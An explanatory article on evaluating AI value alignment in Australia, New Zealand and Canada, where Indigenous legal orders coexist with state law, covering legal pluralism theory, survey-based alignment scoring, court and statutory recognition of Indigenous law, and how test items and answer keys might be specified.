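# Evaluating AI value alignment in countries with Indigenous and state law: Australia, New Zealand and Canada

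## Several legal orders in one country, and what a value-alignment evaluation measures

A value-alignment evaluation tests whether an AI system's answers fit a stated set of human values. Evaluators usually take those values from national surveys and compare a chatbot's answers with the results, one country at a time. This method is harder to apply in Australia, New Zealand and Canada, because Indigenous peoples there have their own laws, which are older than the state and sometimes lead to different answers from state law.

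A man in New Zealand might ask a chatbot who decides where his late wife is buried. She was Māori and named him executor of her will. Her relatives want to take her home and bury her among her ancestors, while he wants to bury her in the city where the couple lived. State law, meaning the country's statutes and court decisions, gives the executor the final say but requires him to take the family's views and customs into account. Tikanga, which is Māori law, values and right practice, generally starts from the wider kin group's claim on its dead, and the relatives argue the matter out before the burial, though the detail varies between tribes. A chatbot that gives only the executor rule answers correctly under state law but leaves out tikanga.

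The two answers also differ in form. *Ubiquity of Legal Pluralism and Its Consequences* (Tamanaha, 2023) contrasts state courts, which apply written rules to facts and produce a winner and a loser, with customary processes, which weigh the relationships involved and look for a settlement that people can live with afterwards. Tamanaha generalises mostly from rural communities in Africa, Asia and the Pacific, so the contrast may fit a Māori family in Auckland less well. But it fits the burial question, where state law gives the decision to a person and tikanga describes a process for reaching it. An evaluator who writes the test question as "Who decides?", with a list of people to choose from, therefore favours the state's way of settling it.

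These laws belong to many peoples. Australia's 2021 census counted 812,728 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, 3.2% of the population. Canada's 2021 census counted about 1.8 million Indigenous people, or 5.0%, and New Zealand's 2023 census counted 887,493 people of Māori ethnicity, or 17.8%. The Canadian figure combines First Nations, Inuit and Métis. First Nations alone comprise more than 600 communities with dozens of languages. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples spoke more than 250 languages when the British arrived. Māori share one language, but their tribes (iwi) and subtribes (hapū) each have their own tikanga. The censuses counted people by how they identify themselves, so the figures don't show how many people live by an Indigenous law, or by which one.

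### When a norm counts as law

A normative order is a body of rules, values and procedures that a group treats as binding, whether or not a state enforces it. Legal pluralism is the coexistence of two or more legal orders in one society or territory. *Legal Pluralism* (Merry, 1988) traces the idea to anthropologists who went to colonised villages to learn how people kept order without European law. They gradually realised that the villagers had both their own law and the coloniser's. From the late 1970s, scholars began to look for legal pluralism in the United States, Britain and other industrial countries.

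The anthropologist Sally Falk Moore (1973), in *Law and Social Change*, describes a union contract in the New York dress trade that limited working hours. A fashionable dress sold for only a few weeks, and no workshop could make a profit without breaking the limits. The union's agent overlooked the breaches, and in return the workshop owner gave the agent whiskey at Christmas and made dresses for the agent's wife. No court would have enforced those gifts, but an owner who stopped giving them would soon have gone out of business. Moore calls such a setting a "semi-autonomous social field" because it can make rules and get people to follow them, but is also subject to rules and pressures from the surrounding society. New legislation often fails to have its intended effect because people already have other obligations, which may be stronger. Evaluators therefore have reason to be cautious, because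 a statute is weak evidence of what people in a community actually do, and a community's own norms will have changed through contact with the state.

John Griffiths's 1986 article "What Is Legal Pluralism?" argued against legal centralism, the belief that only state law is law. Griffiths distinguished weak from strong pluralism. Under weak pluralism, the state permits or prescribes different rules for different groups, such as separate marriage laws for separate religions. Under strong pluralism, people live under legal orders that do not belong to a single system, whether or not the state consents. It is weak pluralism when a New Zealand court weighs tikanga in a burial dispute because the court's own precedents require it, and strong pluralism when a family settles the burial by tikanga without speaking to a lawyer. An evaluator who collects Indigenous norms only from statutes and judgments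 will miss strong pluralism.

Griffiths regarded strong pluralism as an observable fact and weak pluralism as mere legal doctrine. The legal scholar Gordon Woodman, reviewing the debate in 1998, replied that state law is also an observable fact wherever officials act on it, and proposed keeping both strong and weak pluralism as types of legal pluralism. Shahar, in *State, Society and the Relations Between Them*, objects that Griffiths' distinction treats the state as a single block, cleanly separate from society.

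A more damaging objection is that the theory defines "law" too broadly. Merry asked, "Where do we stop speaking of law and find ourselves simply describing social life?" Griffiths had adopted Moore's social field as the definition of law, though Moore had not called its rules law, and concluded that all social control is more or less legal. The law professor Paul Berman later extended the idea to people waiting in line. Definitions that look for institutions with rules and enforcement have much the same problem, because universities and sports leagues have those as well. Under such a definition, calling tikanga law does not distinguish it from the rules of a tennis club. Griffiths eventually accepted the objection and in 2006 recommended dropping the word "law" from the theory and speaking of "normative pluralism" instead.

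In *A Reconstruction of Transnational Legal Pluralism and Law's Foundations* (2021), Tamanaha responds by defining law as whatever people in a given social setting collectively recognise as law, rather than by what it does or how it is built. By this definition, French law is law but Harvard's internal rules are not, because people see them as the rules of an organisation. Māori and Aboriginal law qualify because the communities that live by them recognise them as law. On Tamanaha's account, state law has no deeper foundation than this recognition.

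The legal scholar Ralf Michaels offers a rival theory, in which a legal order is law only in relation to another legal order that recognises it. Tamanaha tests this theory against New Zealand's history. In 1877 Chief Justice Prendergast declared that Māori had no law, and the state withdrew its earlier recognition of Māori custom. On Michaels's theory, Māori law would then have ceased to exist as far as the state was concerned, and returned when the state recognised it again a century later. But Māori communities kept living by it in the meantime. This seems a strong argument against making state recognition part of the definition of law.

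A drawback of Tamanaha's test, which he acknowledges, is that it requires a rough shared sense of what "law" means before anyone can ask what a community recognises as law. Tikanga covers values and good conduct as well as rules that an English speaker would readily call law, so someone still has to decide which parts qualify. *Legal Pluralism and Analytical Jurisprudence* argues that pluralists wrongly attribute to mainstream legal philosophers the view that all law is state law. If so, a person could accept tikanga as law without being a legal pluralist.

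For much of their work, evaluators can use the term "normative order" instead of "legal order". The distinction matters when people disagree about what a norm is, because a legal order, unlike an opinion, has people or procedures with the standing to settle the disagreement.

### From survey question to score

An evaluator first chooses the values to test and the reference group, the people whose judgments decide whether an answer counts as aligned. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested individualism against collectivism and used the populations of ten countries as reference groups. The evaluator then chooses the items, which are the questions or situations the model has to respond to. The 2026 study used ten personal dilemmas, on matters such as marriage and authority at work. Other evaluations reuse survey questions almost word for word.

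The human answers usually come from an existing survey. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Santurkar and colleagues (2023) built the OpinionQA test from American opinion polls, and that Durmus and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA from the World Values Survey and Pew's international polls. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes these as two widely used tests of their kind. A test built this way can include only the questions the survey organisation asked and the groups it sampled in sufficient numbers.

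The model's answers need to be collected carefully because the wording of a question can affect them. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, found that Google's LaMDA, a model from 2022, gave divergent answers about family when the question changed from "important" to "unimportant". LaMDA is long out of date and newer models may be steadier, but Johnson's precautions are still sensible. Johnson turns each World Values Survey question into several paraphrased prompts, scores how likely the model is to give each possible answer, and rescales those likelihoods to sum to one. Johnson then averages across the paraphrases, corrects for any general leaning towards particular answer labels, and compares the resulting distribution with the survey's.

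Last comes the score. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which compared ten models with European survey respondents, uses a simple one. For each person and each question,

$$A = 1 - \frac{|a_{\text{person}} - a_{\text{model}}|}{R}$$

where the two $a$ terms are the answers and $R$ is the width of the answer scale. If a person answers 3 on a scale from 0 to 10 and the model answers 7, the score is 0.6. The study averages this over all the questions, and then over all the people in a group. Its ten models scored between 0.581 and 0.745 for the whole population.

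An average like this can hide disagreement within a group. Suppose half of a group thinks that the executor alone should decide about the burial and scores the statement 10, and the other half scores it 0. A model that always answers 5 matches the group's average but agrees with nobody in it. For this reason, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, recommend comparing whole distributions of answers, using standard measures of the distance between them.

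*When AI Speaks*, a completed evaluation, collected 840 responses from three leading models, used a language model to grade them, and compared the grades with each country's survey results. The responses were more individualist than the survey results, by 0.76 points on average and by 1.85 in Nigeria. But a single national figure can't show which of Nigeria's many peoples, including the Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa, hold values that the responses failed to match, and a single figure for Canada would have the same limitation.

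### Three goals for a model with a divided public

Sorensen and colleagues also distinguished three things a "pluralistic" model might do, and later work has kept their terms. The burial question can illustrate all three.

Overton pluralism is named after the "Overton window", political science's term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. Its answer to the widower would cover the executor's right, the kin group's claim, and the way relatives usually settle such matters. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports training even a single small model to answer this way, so the harder problem is probably deciding what goes in the window. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, and say that answers below a minimum level of support could be dropped. With a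 threshold of 5% in a national Australian sample, an answer that every Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander person supported, and nobody else did, would be excluded.

Their definitions create a second problem. They distinguish "reasonable" answers from "correct" ones, which someone can verify conclusively or nearly everyone accepts. The executor rule looks correct in this sense because a lawyer can look it up. An evaluator might then treat state law as fact but Māori law as opinion, even though an expert in that tribe's tikanga could confirm the tikanga answer much as a lawyer confirms the executor rule.

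Steerable pluralism means that a model can faithfully follow a perspective that someone specifies. If asked to answer according to the tikanga of the wife's own tribe, a steerable model would explain how that tribe handles the matter. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels invite stereotypes, and "Māori" and "Aboriginal" are very broad labels. *When AI Speaks* gives some evidence for this concern. All three models changed their answers when the prompt named a country, but for Japan they reproduced traditional stereotypes, while the survey showed that present-day Japanese people hold more individualist views.

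Under distributional pluralism, the model gives each answer as often as the reference population does. If 70% of Māori and 10% of everyone else would leave the burial to the kin group (both numbers are invented), the national figure would be about 21%, because Māori are 17.8% of the population. A model matched to New Zealand as a whole would then favour the kin group about one time in five, and a model matched to Māori would do so seven times in ten. The same split between Indigenous and other Australians would give about 12% nationally. A model matched only to non-Indigenous Australians would favour the kin group 10% of the time, just two points below the national figure. Sorensen and colleagues raise but leave open the question of who the target population should be for a general-purpose chatbot.

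### Opinion group or separate authority

One response is to use smaller reference groups. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) acknowledges that national figures hide Indigenous and other differences within a country, and notes that its method would work for any group with detailed survey data. Better surveys of Indigenous people would help, because they have little weight in a national sample. But the paper also warns that "alignment is not legitimacy". Its scores measure agreement with a description of what people think, which doesn't show that a norm has authority.

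The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, a non-binding resolution, in 2007. Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States voted against it, but all four later endorsed it. Article 5, as Tamanaha quotes it, recognises Indigenous peoples' right "to maintain and strengthen their distinct political, legal, economic, social and cultural institutions".

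A right to legal institutions goes beyond a right to have one's opinions counted. The central question for an evaluator in these three countries is therefore whether an Indigenous people is an opinion group in a national sample or holds separate authority over norms. If it is an opinion group, a good survey should supply its answers, weighted by its share of the population. If it holds authority, its population size is irrelevant, and even a perfect survey of its members would be the wrong way to establish its norms. A poll of a tribe's members is no better a way to establish its tikanga than a poll of New Zealanders is to establish the country's law of wills.

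The case for separate authority is strong on questions about what an Indigenous law requires, but weaker on questions about what Indigenous people want from a chatbot. Tamanaha points out that people who live with several legal orders often choose whichever one serves them in a given case, and that customary systems in many societies treat women unequally. Some members of a people will disagree with its law or prefer the state's, and an evaluation that consulted only the recognised authorities would leave them out.

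## Which Indigenous laws the state recognises in Australia, New Zealand and Canada

Courts and parliaments in all three countries have given effect to some Indigenous norms. An evaluator could use their judgments and statutes to list the norms that count. The list would be easy to check, but it would be short, would differ by subject and by state or province, and could change after an election. In October and November 2026, voters in British Columbia and in the Australian state of Victoria elected governments that had promised to repeal laws of this kind.

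Colonists often made treaties with Indigenous nations in Canada and New Zealand, but Britain made none when it asserted sovereignty over Australia, the legal scholar Harry Hobbs writes in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *The new Victorian government has vowed to repeal the First Nations Treaty*. Canada has also protected Indigenous rights in its constitution since 1982. In Australia and New Zealand, recognition depends mostly on ordinary statutes and on the common law, which judges develop case by case, and parliaments can override both.

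### Australia

Until 1992, Australian courts treated the continent as land that nobody had owned when the British arrived. The Meriam people of the Murray Islands, in Torres Strait, challenged that view in Mabo v Queensland (No 2), and six of the seven judges of the High Court, Australia's highest court, agreed with them. Justice Brennan, who wrote the leading judgment, held that native title "has its origin in and is given its content by" the traditional laws and customs of the people who hold it. The judges recognised the title of the Meriam people as a whole and left the division of the land among families to Meriam law.

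Native title ends in state law if the people stop observing the laws and customs behind it, or if the Crown (the state) validly grants the land to someone else on terms inconsistent with native title. Parliament put the main rules into the Native Title Act 1993. In Fejo v Northern Territory (1998), the High Court held that a grant of freehold, which is full private ownership, ends native title permanently, even if the Crown later gets the land back. The Larrakia people, who brought that case over land near Darwin, could still regard the land as theirs under Larrakia law, but no Australian court would enforce the claim.

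The High Court also set a date after which Indigenous law could no longer create new land rights that the state would recognise. In Yorta Yorta v Victoria (2002), about land along the Murray River, the leading judgment held that native title must derive from laws that existed when Britain claimed sovereignty, because after that there could be "no parallel law-making system". Those laws may adapt, but the people must have kept observing them more or less without interruption. The trial judge had found that the Yorta Yorta people's ancestors stopped doing so in the nineteenth century, and the High Court let the finding stand, so the claim failed. The decision is weak evidence of what Yorta Yorta people regard as binding today, because norms they had revived or created after colonisation could not help their case.

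Even when a claim succeeds, state law changes the Indigenous norm it recognises. In Western Australia v Ward (2002), the High Court acknowledged that Aboriginal peoples' connection to land is religious or spiritual, and that the Native Title Act requires judges to break that connection up into separate rights, such as a right to hunt or to camp. A list of native title rights is therefore a poor summary of a people's land law.

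Australia's High Court refused any recognition to Indigenous criminal law in Walker v New South Wales (1994), within three years of recognising Indigenous land law. Denis Walker, a Noonuccal man facing a criminal charge in New South Wales, argued that Aboriginal criminal law had survived colonisation just as native title had. Chief Justice Mason struck out the claim, holding that no other body of law can operate beside Australian criminal law. Mason also held that even if Aboriginal criminal law had survived British settlement, general criminal statutes had since extinguished it.

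The Australian Law Reform Commission, a federal advisory body, had proposed a middle course in 1986, after nine years of work. Its report, Recognition of Aboriginal Customary Laws, recommended recognising those laws for particular purposes and advised against writing them into a code or setting up a general system of Aboriginal courts. Officials would treat a couple who had married under customary law as married in matters such as inheritance or accident compensation. Judges would consider customary law in sentencing, and a person who killed in the belief that customary law required it could be guilty of manslaughter instead of murder. The Commission drafted a federal statute, but Parliament never passed it.

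But Parliament later restricted how judges could use customary law in sentencing. In a Northern Territory case, an older man had received a short sentence for abusing a girl promised to him in marriage under customary law, which caused public anger. A 2006 amendment to the federal Crimes Act then barred judges from using customary law or cultural practice to treat a federal offence as less or more serious when deciding bail or sentence. In 2007 Parliament extended the bar to offences under Northern Territory law. It doesn't cover offences under state law, so a judge in Western Australia has more freedom to consider customary law than a judge in the Northern Territory.

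Later cases showed what the bar covered. In R v Wunungmurra (2009), a Yolngu man from Arnhem Land, in the Territory's north, had attacked his wife. Justice Southwood held that evidence of Yolngu law could not reduce the seriousness of the offence but could still bear on the man's character and prospects of rehabilitation. In another case, a builder had put a toilet on a sacred site at Numbulwar, and the bar prevented the court from treating the offence as more serious because it broke the custodians' law. Parliament had not intended this result, and in 2012 it made an exception for offences against cultural heritage.

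Queensland provides the clearest recent case of a parliament recognising an Indigenous norm. Torres Strait Islander families have a long-standing practice, kupai omasker, in which parents permanently give a child to relatives or friends to raise. State law did not recognise the practice, so a child's birth certificate often did not name the people raising the child. The Meriba Omasker Kaziw Kazipa Act, which the Queensland parliament passed in September 2020, lets both sets of parents apply to a commissioner for a cultural recognition order. The order transfers legal parentage, and the child can get a new birth certificate. The Act applies only to this practice and only in Queensland, and it does not cover Aboriginal child-rearing customs.

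Victoria took a broader approach in November 2025, when its government signed a treaty with the First Peoples' Assembly, which Aboriginal Victorians elect. Hobbs describes it as the first treaty between any Australian government and First Peoples. The Statewide Treaty Act gives the treaty legal effect and creates Gellung Warl, an institution made up of the Assembly and two other bodies, one that monitors government performance and one that continues the work of a public inquiry into the effects of colonisation. Separate legislation covers the Treaty Authority, an independent umpire in treaty negotiations, and the fund that supports First Peoples in those negotiations.

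These laws recognise Aboriginal political authority more than they recognise Aboriginal law. The Assembly advises government and makes some decisions, but the psychologist Westerman (2026) points out in *Governing for All Victorians Means All Victorians* that it has no veto over Parliament. The treaty legislation does not set out what the law of any particular Aboriginal people in Victoria requires.

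The state election of November 2026 put even this in doubt. The new premier, Jess Wilson, had promised to repeal the treaty and confirmed the plan after taking office (Brennan, 2026, *New Vic Premier removes Indigenous flags from briefing room*). Westerman gives the government's timetable as 100 days and notes that Queensland has already undone a legislated treaty process. On 5 December 2026 repeal was still only a plan, so the treaty laws were in force. Because several statutes are involved, repealing the Statewide Treaty Act alone would not remove the Treaty Authority or the fund.

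The lawyer Jabri Markwell (2026), in *Jess Wilson plans to repeal the Treaty*, argues that repeal could breach racial discrimination law. There is a precedent. While the Meriam people's claim was under way, Queensland passed a statute to wipe out whatever rights they had. In 1988 the High Court held the statute invalid because it conflicted with the federal Racial Discrimination Act. But the precedent may not help much, because that statute took away property rights that other Queenslanders kept. The same argument is harder to apply to an elected assembly that a parliament created no more than two years ago. Independent Australia's *Victoria’s Treaty repeal threatens a historic path to reconciliation* argues that repeal cannot extinguish First Nations' sovereignty. On that view, the treaty acknowledged an authority that existed before it and continues without it.

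### New Zealand

By 1908, three decades after Prendergast's declaration that Māori had no law, New Zealand courts accepted a Māori custom as part of the common law if it passed a three-part test. In Public Trustee v Loasby, a case about the cost of a tangi, a Māori funeral gathering, the judge asked whether the custom existed generally, whether it contradicted any statute, and whether it was reasonable. The last condition let colonial judges reject customs they thought unreasonable, whatever Māori thought of them.

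The Supreme Court set this approach aside in Ellis v R (2022). Peter Ellis, a childcare worker convicted of sexual offences against children, had died before the Court could hear his appeal. Experts in tikanga advised that a person's mana (standing and authority) continues to matter after death. The judges let the appeal continue by three to two, and the Court later quashed the convictions. All five judges accepted that tikanga has a place in the development of the common law where it is relevant. The same majority held that the colonial tests no longer apply and that judges should work out the relationship between tikanga and the common law case by case.

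Ellis was not Māori, so an evaluator who uses tikanga only for questions from Māori users may miss other cases where it matters. Tikanga was already part of other general areas of law. The executor's duty to weigh it before a burial comes from Takamore v Clarke (2012). In 2021 the Supreme Court held that a seabed mining decision had to take account of tikanga because the statute referred to "any other applicable law".

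Lower courts have since limited how litigants can use Ellis. MinterEllison's *Tikanga and Aotearoa New Zealand law, āke āke āke?* (2026), a law firm article, describes several cases from 2025. In one, Tuariki Delamere, a former immigration minister, asked the court to order Immigration New Zealand to align its policies with tikanga principles of kinship and care. Justice Boldt struck out the case because Delamere had not challenged any particular decision, and added that Ellis does not require wholesale revision of existing law.

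In Hata v Attorney-General, a hapū of the Whakatōhea tribe asked for declarations that its tikanga governed its dealings with the Crown and with the trust that represents the tribe. Tikanga was the relevant law, but Justice Isac declined to make the declarations. According to MinterEllison, the judge reasoned that tikanga loses its meaning in the abstract, that its principles can conflict, and that it governs how people reach a decision as well as what they decide. A court that steps in too early may therefore itself breach tikanga. Justice Isac thought that judges might instead put a case on hold while the parties use a tikanga process, unless no such process is available, the matter is urgent, or settling the dispute that way is unrealistic.

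Courts also refuse to rank one tribe's tikanga above another's. When several tribes claimed a connection to Auckland's Westhaven marina, the Environment Court found that Ngāti Whātua's was the strongest. The court said it was describing relationships in one place at one time, not preferring Ngāti Whātua's tikanga. Such a judgment therefore doesn't give evaluators a single tikanga position on coastal development.

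New Zealand's Parliament can reverse court decisions, and did so in October 2025. Under the Marine and Coastal Area (Takutai Moana) Act 2011, a Māori group can obtain customary marine title, a set of rights over a stretch of coast. The group must hold the area in accordance with tikanga and have used and occupied it exclusively since 1840 without substantial interruption. MinterEllison describes the 2025 amendment as a reset of this test, meant to undo a broad interpretation by the courts. The amendment also applies retrospectively to decisions made after 25 July 2024, so a group could win recognition in court and then lose it even though its tikanga had not changed.

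In September 2025 the Justice Minister, Paul Goldsmith, warned that the courts' use of tikanga was giving New Zealand a "bespoke" and "unpredictable" legal system, and said the Government was willing to pass laws to override court decisions. Māori lawyers replied that judges had been "careful, principled, and incremental". The 2025 cases support the lawyers, since in each of them the judge confined tikanga to particular facts or to its proper forum. But the minister has a point about predictability, because three of the five judges in Ellis replaced a fixed test with a case-by-case approach, which must make the next result harder to foresee, at least until more judgments accumulate.

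As of February 2026, the amendment had changed the rules for the coast, but Ellis still applied. MinterEllison reported that courts were routinely applying tikanga, where relevant, in employment and resource management cases. The next major test may be Smith v Fonterra, in which Mike Smith, a Māori climate campaigner, is suing big greenhouse gas emitters, one of which MinterEllison represents. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the trial judge must consider tikanga, and the hearing was due to begin in April 2027.

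### Canada

Of the three countries, Canada gives Indigenous rights the strongest protection. Section 35 of the Constitution Act, 1982 recognises and affirms the "existing aboriginal and treaty rights" of First Nations, Inuit and Métis. The word "existing" excludes rights that the Crown had validly ended before 1982. Since then, governments have not been able to end these rights by ordinary legislation, but the Supreme Court held in R v Sparrow (1990) that a government may limit a right if it can justify the limit.

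For rights other than land title, the usual test comes from R v Van der Peet (1996), which requires a claimant to show that the right rests on a practice, custom or tradition integral to the people's distinctive culture before contact with Europeans. A First Nation would have trouble meeting this test for a norm it adopted in 1950, even if every member regards the norm as binding. As in Yorta Yorta, a date therefore restricts what state law will recognise.

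Recognition in Canada is much older than section 35. In Connolly v Woolrich (1867), a Quebec court accepted that a fur trader had validly married a Cree woman under Cree custom, and let one of their children inherit on that basis. In *Bill C-39, DRIPA, Gitxaała and the unfinished land question in BC*, Brown (2026), a member of the Gitxaała Nation on British Columbia's north coast, points to Calder v British Columbia (1973). Most of the judges in that case accepted that Aboriginal title existed at common law without formal recognition by the Crown. They split on whether the Nisga'a people's title had since ended.

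In Pastion v Dene Tha' First Nation (2018), the Federal Court went further and treated Indigenous law as law, not only as evidence for a right. The case concerned an election dispute in a First Nation in northern Alberta, which the Nation's own appeal board had decided under the Nation's election rules. Justice Grammond left the board's decision in place. He wrote that Indigenous legal traditions "form part of the law of the land" and that Indigenous decision-makers are better placed than non-Indigenous courts to interpret them. Lawyers often quote the first remark, but it comes from a single trial-level judge in a case about First Nation elections, where federal statute already allows communities to use their own rules. It doesn't show that a Canadian court would apply Dene law to a contract or a theft.

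Recognition goes furthest in child welfare. A Canadian federal Act of 2019 affirms that Indigenous peoples' right of self-government includes authority over child and family services. An Indigenous governing body must first reach an agreement with the federal and provincial governments, or spend a year making reasonable efforts to reach one. Its child welfare law then has the force of federal law and prevails over conflicting provincial laws. Quebec challenged the Act, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld all of it in 2024.

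Even here, an Indigenous provision does not apply where it would be contrary to the child's best interests, and federal minimum standards and human rights law remain in force. The judges held that Parliament had the power to affirm a right of self-government over child welfare and to bind the federal government by doing so, but they did not decide the largest question, whether section 35 itself contains that right. That question would arise again if a later Parliament repealed the Act.

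Canada's statutes on the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples have been less stable. British Columbia passed its Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act (DRIPA) in 2019, and the federal Parliament passed a similar Act in 2021. Both require the government to take all necessary measures to make its laws consistent with the Declaration. Neither Act adopts the law of any Indigenous people, but this duty could lead to wider recognition because Article 5 of the Declaration covers Indigenous legal institutions.

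The Gitxaała and Ehattesaht First Nations tested British Columbia's Act (DRIPA) by challenging the province's online system for registering mineral claims. FVN's *BC Attorney General Asks Supreme Court of Canada to Hold Off* (2026), a Canadian Press report, summarises the rulings. In 2023 Justice Ross found that the province had a duty to consult the two nations, but that DRIPA had not brought the Declaration into provincial law and gave them no remedy. In 2025 the province's Court of Appeal reversed the finding on DRIPA by two to one. It held that the Crown has a statutory duty to consult and cooperate with Indigenous peoples in addressing inconsistencies between provincial laws and the Declaration.

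After the ruling, David Eby, the premier at the time, provoked outrage by trying to change the Act (Waters, 2026, *B.C.’s DRIPA drama, explained*). In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the province's appeal. The Conservatives won the October election after promising to repeal the Act, and in November the new premier, Lorne Doerkson, instructed two ministers to do so. Legislators had passed the Act unanimously seven years earlier (Joveski, 2026, *UBCIC Grand Chief warns of legal battles*). Stewart Phillip, who leads the Union of British Columbia Indian Chiefs, told reporters that repeal would bring more uncertainty and long court fights.

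On 2 December 2026 the attorney general, Caroline Elliott, asked the Supreme Court to postpone the appeal until after the spring 2027 legislative session (Joveski, 2026, *B.C. seeks pause in Supreme Court case*). She argued that repeal would make almost the whole case moot. Until the legislature or the Supreme Court acts, the Court of Appeal's interpretation is the law in British Columbia.

Repeal would remove the province's power under DRIPA to share decisions with an Indigenous government or make them depend on its consent. Follett Hosgood (2026), in *Amidst DRIPA Criticism, BC Claims a Win for Collaborative Decision-Making*, describes the approval of the Eskay Creek mine as the first consent-based decision with a First Nation. In July 2026 the province signed an agreement that requires the Simpcw First Nation's consent for a copper mine, according to Bennett Jones' *BC Signs DRIPA Agreement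 Requiring Simpcw Consent for Yellowhead Copper Project* (2026). But repeal would not affect section 35, as Elliott acknowledged, and the province cannot repeal the federal Act. Brown's point also applies here, since Aboriginal title did not begin with DRIPA.

### What a test item has to specify

Adoption is convenient for comparing the three countries because Indigenous families in all of them adopt children under their own customs. Evaluators might ask an AI whether such an adoption makes the new parents the child's legal parents under state law.

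| Place | Effect in state law |
|---|---|
| Queensland | Yes for Torres Strait Islander families who obtain a cultural recognition order under the 2020 Act |
| New Zealand | Generally no, under the Adoption Act 1955, though the child may inherit Māori land if the tikanga of the family or hapū allows it |
| British Columbia | Yes if a court recognises the adoption, under the province's Adoption Act |

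A question about whether "Indigenous adoption" is legally valid in general therefore has no correct answer. An evaluator has to name the place and the people as well as the subject, because how a state treats one subject reveals little about how it treats another. A model that inferred from Mabo that Australian courts also accept Aboriginal criminal law would be wrong.

The date matters as much. Suppose an item asks whether British Columbia has a legal duty to bring its laws into line with the UN Declaration. Justice Ross's 2023 judgment supports "no", or at least no duty that a court would enforce. The 2025 appeal supports "yes", which was still the answer in early December 2026. By the summer of 2027 it may be "no" again. If the answer changes and the evaluator is still using a key written in 2026, a model with newer information will lose marks for being right. The evaluator could put a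 date in the question ("As of 5 December 2026, ...") or recheck the key before each run. A fixed date makes scores comparable over time, while rechecking better tests whether a chatbot gives people current advice. For Victoria's treaty, an evaluator might reasonably want both.

State-recognised law doesn't capture strong pluralism, where people follow norms without the state's recognition. In Canada's Northwest Territories, officials have advised caribou hunters to take males so that the herd can keep reproducing. Under Dene law, killing off the males is a serious wrong, comparable to killing all the elder men of a community, because older animals pass knowledge to younger ones. A test built from statutes and government guidance would mark "take males" as the right answer.

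An evaluator therefore has to label each item as testing either what state law recognises or what a community holds binding. Someone asking whether a hospital will accept their signature as a parent needs to know what state law recognises, while someone asking how to behave on another people's land may need to know what that community holds binding. A score combining both kinds of item would be hard to interpret, because a model could do well with thorough knowledge of the case law and none of the communities.

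A test item's wording has to match its label. In some Aboriginal communities, people use "law" for the state's system and "lore" for their own, while others, including the Yolngu, insist that their own system is law. If an item asks what "the law" requires, a model might answer from state law even if it knows the Indigenous law.

Items about community norms also need dates. Heiltsuk leaders, on British Columbia's central coast, discuss their nation's laws at ceremonial feasts called potlatches, where they revise or reaffirm them. An answer that was right before a potlatch may be out of date after it.

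## How a customary norm is established and turned into a test item

People who write factual tests for chatbots prefer questions with one right answer because they are easy to mark. OpenAI's SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, each meant to have "a single, indisputable answer". One asks for the founding year of Sonsón, a municipality in Colombia. An official record settles the year, but *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026), an audit of SimpleQA, points out that other histories of the same place, including those from before the municipality existed, don't fit the question.

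Many Indigenous norms also fit this format poorly. The right answer may depend on the place, the occasion, or how the people involved are related. Elders may hold the norm orally, which leaves an evaluator with no document to check. A people may restrict knowledge of it to those with a certain role, sex or level of initiation. The norm may also be a procedure, as tikanga is in the burial dispute, in which case an answer key that names a winner misstates it.

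Zahra and colleagues tried to measure how often a fixed answer and the exclusion of oral knowledge go together. By their criteria, 24.0% of the SimpleQA questions presume a single truth, 12.9% exclude oral or community knowledge, and 12.8% do both. Nearly every question that excluded oral knowledge therefore also presumed a single truth. If the two features were unrelated, about 3.1% of the questions would have both. They say the design of their criteria did not cause this overlap, but it probably contributed, since software did the first round of scoring and a question that asks for a year is likely to meet both criteria.

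The Anishinaabe legal scholar Aaron Mills has a deeper objection, which CRIDAQ (2021), a research centre in Montreal, summarises from a talk. On Mills's account, people draw on sacred stories, family stories, and teachings from the land and from elders to judge how to act responsibly in their situation. A story has no determinate requirement until somebody engages with it, and two people can experience it differently. Mills does not count the resulting judgments as norms, because they have no meaning outside their immediate context. If Mills is right, an evaluator could test whether a model knows how people reach such judgments, but could not write an answer key for the judgments themselves.

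Mills's account can't cover every Indigenous law, because some are written and quite definite. For example, the Red River Métis' rules for their 1840 buffalo hunt forbade running buffalo on the Sabbath. A test question about that rule has a correct answer that a historian can check.

### Borrows's five sources

In *Indigenous Legal Traditions in Canada*, the Anishinaabe legal scholar Borrows (2006) sorts Indigenous laws by where people understand them to come from. He wrote for the Law Commission of Canada, not test designers, but his five sources suggest what evidence an evaluator would need. The last column of the table is an inference from his account.

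| Source | How the law arises | Can people change it? | What an evaluator would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divine (or sacred) | The Creator gave it | No | The word of those entitled to teach it |
| Natural | People discover it by observing the physical and spiritual world | No | People who know that land and its teachings |
| Positivistic | Leaders proclaim it, for instance in a feast hall or council house | Yes | The proclamation, with its date and the leader's authority |
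| Deliberative | People work it out in councils, circles and other meetings | Yes | An account of the meeting from those who took part |
| Customary | It grows out of settled patterns of behaviour | Yes | Evidence of conduct over time, and of little dispute about it |

Most peoples have laws from several of these sources, often in layers, so an evaluator can't assign a whole people to one row. A survey is reasonable evidence for at most the customary row. Even there, an evaluator would have to ask what people do and expect of each other rather than what they approve of.

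An evaluator whose informants give two versions of a norm should record both, along with who resolves the difference, rather than drop the norm. Borrows writes that a custom gains legal force when there is little dispute about the rights and duties involved, but he also regards differing interpretations as healthy, provided the people have an authoritative way to settle the matter when conflict is intense.

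Some laws are entirely unavailable to an evaluator. Borrows explains that a person may need a particular position, a ceremony or long effort to receive them, and he compares these restrictions to the privilege that protects cabinet discussions. He acknowledges that some Indigenous laws were and are "decidedly undemocratic", but he thinks Canadian law, especially the Indian Act of 1876, is now the most likely barrier to wider participation.

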